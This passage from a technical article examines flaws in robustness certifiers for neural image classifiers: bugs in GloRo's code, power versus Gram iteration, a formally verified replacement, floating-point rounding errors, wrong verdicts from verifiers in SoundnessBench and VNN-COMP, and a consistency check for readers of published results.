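In a toy network with such a layer, the code estimated the layer's norm as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, 6% below the true value. The error grows as the weights shrink. In the MNIST network, repeated halving made the second-to-last layer's estimate far too small, while the code computed the last layer's contribution directly and correctly, so the product of the two was much too low. Someone could publish a network with weights like these and invite users to confirm its robustness with GloRo's code.

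The second error occurs when several classes tie for the highest score. The code leaves all of them out of the comparison instead of only the predicted class. If all scores are equal, nothing remains to compare, and the code certifies the input at any radius, although its margin is zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs by gradient descent for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The third error comes from rounding. With weights near 10⁻³⁸, the code computes a Lipschitz bound of exactly zero, so it also certifies everything.

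### Why power iteration gives radii that are too large

Power iteration would still be unsafe for certification if the safeguard were fixed. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector, and power iteration estimates it by measuring the stretch of one vector at a time. That stretch can't exceed the maximum, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Stopping early therefore makes L too small and the certified radius, margin / (√2 · L), too large.

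Take the matrix

M = [2 0; 0 1],

which doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second alone. Its spectral norm is 2. Multiplying by MᵀM quadruples the first entry, so power iteration from (0.1, 1) moves through (0.4, 1), (1.6, 1) and (6.4, 1), apart from rescaling. M turns (0.4, 1) into (0.8, 1), which is 1.189 times as long, so the estimate after one iteration is 1.189.

Tobler and colleagues instead use *Gram iteration*, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It relies on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. Replacing M with MᵀM squares the spectral norm, so after n replacements the 2ⁿ-th root of the Frobenius norm is still an upper bound on the spectral norm of the original matrix. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value much larger than the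 others. In the example, the matrices are [4 0; 0 1], [16 0; 0 1] and [256 0; 0 1].

| Iterations | Power iteration | Resulting radius | Gram iteration | Resulting radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 97% too large | 2.236 | 11% too small |
| 1 | 1.189 | 68% too large | 2.031 | 1.5% too small |
| 2 | 1.777 | 13% too large | 2.001 | 0.05% too small |
| 3 | 1.982 | 0.9% too large | 2.000002 | 0.0001% too small |

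Stopping Gram iteration early loses some certificates but never creates a false one. Power iteration can create false certificates, and an unlucky start can make it fail completely. If it starts from (0, 1), its estimate stays at 1, which makes every certified radius twice as large as it should be. Errors also multiply across layers, so if the estimate for each of eight layers is 1% too low, the product is almost 8% too low.

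A slightly low estimate does little harm during training, because a sound method can compute the final certificates afterwards. For this reason, Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code adequate for training.

### What the replacement proves and assumes

The replacement is written in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs about the code. It first computes a Lipschitz bound for the difference between each pair of class scores. This bound is the product of the norms of all layers except the last, times the distance between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. For each list of scores, it then checks that the top score exceeds every other score by more than that pair's bound times ε.

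Tobler and colleagues proved that the computed bounds are never too low. They also proved that if the check succeeds, every input that produces those scores is robust at ε. The code uses exact fractions, and when it shortens a number to save time, it adds a bound on the resulting error.

The proof assumes some standard mathematics, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the two facts about matrix norms behind Gram iteration. Users must also trust Dafny. The proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms and assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers.

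The table gives results for three networks trained with GloRo. The time is for computing the Lipschitz bounds, which happens once per network.

| Data and ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified by GloRo's code | Certified by the verified code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.41% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.57% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
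| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.17% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Checking an image's scores afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds. The two programs differ by at most 0.22 percentage points, so the errors probably had little effect on published results for normally trained networks. The errors matter when someone else supplies the weights or the inputs. The low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from the network rather than the certifier, since GloRo's code gives almost the same figure. Tobler and colleagues suspect that fully connected ReLU networks lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on this data.

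### Rounding in the network itself

Real networks compute in floating point, which rounds after almost every operation and can break properties that hold for exact numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of x / (|x| + 1), which always rises with x in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

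Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding to find inputs for which a complete verifier's robustness claims were false. A Lipschitz certificate usually understates robustness. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this slack absorbs the rounding, using the verified certifier and the same three networks.

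False certificates existed only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found none at the radii in the table. Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding one million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge intermediate values cause large rounding errors. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10.

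A larger Lipschitz bound can't fix this, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead computes a separate limit on the rounding error over the whole ball and requires the margin to cover that as well. The new check rejected every false certificate the searches had found. It lowers certified accuracy by 0.2 points on MNIST and 1.1 points on Fashion MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy falls from 35.95% to 16.96%. The drop is larger there because CIFAR-10 images have a large Euclidean norm compared with the radius of 0.141, which makes the allowance for rounding relatively large. Measuring part of the error with a 64-bit run of the network raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.52%, recovering more than half the loss.

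Murray also reduced the time needed to compute CIFAR-10's Lipschitz bounds from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven limit on its rounding error. A proof assistant checked the theory, but the program that produced these results is unverified Python.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

One way to account for rounding is to translate a network into C code and apply a general program verifier. Manino and colleagues ran eight such tools on 912 small problems with known answers. On average, 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were wrong, and the rest were inconclusive. About 22% of the definite verdicts were wrong. In 215 of the 225 wrong verdicts, the tools reported a violation that did not exist, an error that would lower a certified accuracy. The other ten, all from one tool, were false proofs of safety, which would inflate it. These results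 do not apply to specialised neural network verifiers such as α,β-CROWN.

Testing specialised verifiers for false proofs is harder, because often nobody knows whether an undecided image is robust. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this by training networks to have hidden adversarial examples. They chose a point near the edge of each perturbation ball and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the rest of the ball as robust as possible. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 across 26 small networks. Any proof that a ball containing one of these points is robust must be false.

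Three verifiers gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. Both relied on a library that computed bounds as if neighbouring windows never overlapped, so its bounds were silently wrong when they did. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. Verifiers that share a library can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 19 of 20 non-robust cases on vision transformers as robust, and the exact cause is still unknown.

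*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version of this benchmark in which every query has a counterexample, so any reported proof is probably due to a bug.

### When a counterexample counts

If one verifier reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers of the annual competition check the counterexample. Earlier editions accepted small violations of the specification to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance could make both answers count as correct. For example, a network might be robust throughout a ball of radius 0.01 but have an adversarial example just outside it, which would be accepted under the tolerance.

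Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run it through a fixed version of standard software and check the output scores. If the scores also satisfy the specification exactly, the counterexample refutes any rival proof. If they miss by at most 0.0001, for example because the wrong class trails by 0.00005, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but it cannot be used to penalise a verifier that reported a proof. Borderline cases can depend on rounding in that software.

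### A check for readers

If a paper reports a certified accuracy above the accuracy under attack for the same network, inputs, norm and radius, something is wrong with the certifier, the attack code or the reporting. For randomized smoothing, this test applies only if the attack targets the smoothed classifier, and even then a small excess could be chance. GloRo's code fails the test on the MNIST network with halved and doubled weights, where it reported 98.42% certified accuracy but accuracy under attack was at most 13.2%.

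De Palma's TinyImageNet student seems to fail only because its two figures cover different sets of images, and Chiron and colleagues' network with a bound of 1 seems to fail only because the two radii differ.

A certifier can be unsound even when its certified accuracy is below the accuracy under attack. Suppose it certifies 60 of 100 correctly classified images, an attack succeeds on five of those 60, and 20 of the uncertified images survive the attack. Accuracy under attack is then 75%, above the certified accuracy of 60%, yet five certificates are false. Comparing the results image by image would reveal them, because a single certified image with a valid adversarial example inside the radius proves an error. Even that comparison misses false certificates when the attack is too weak, as the hidden examples in SoundnessBench show.
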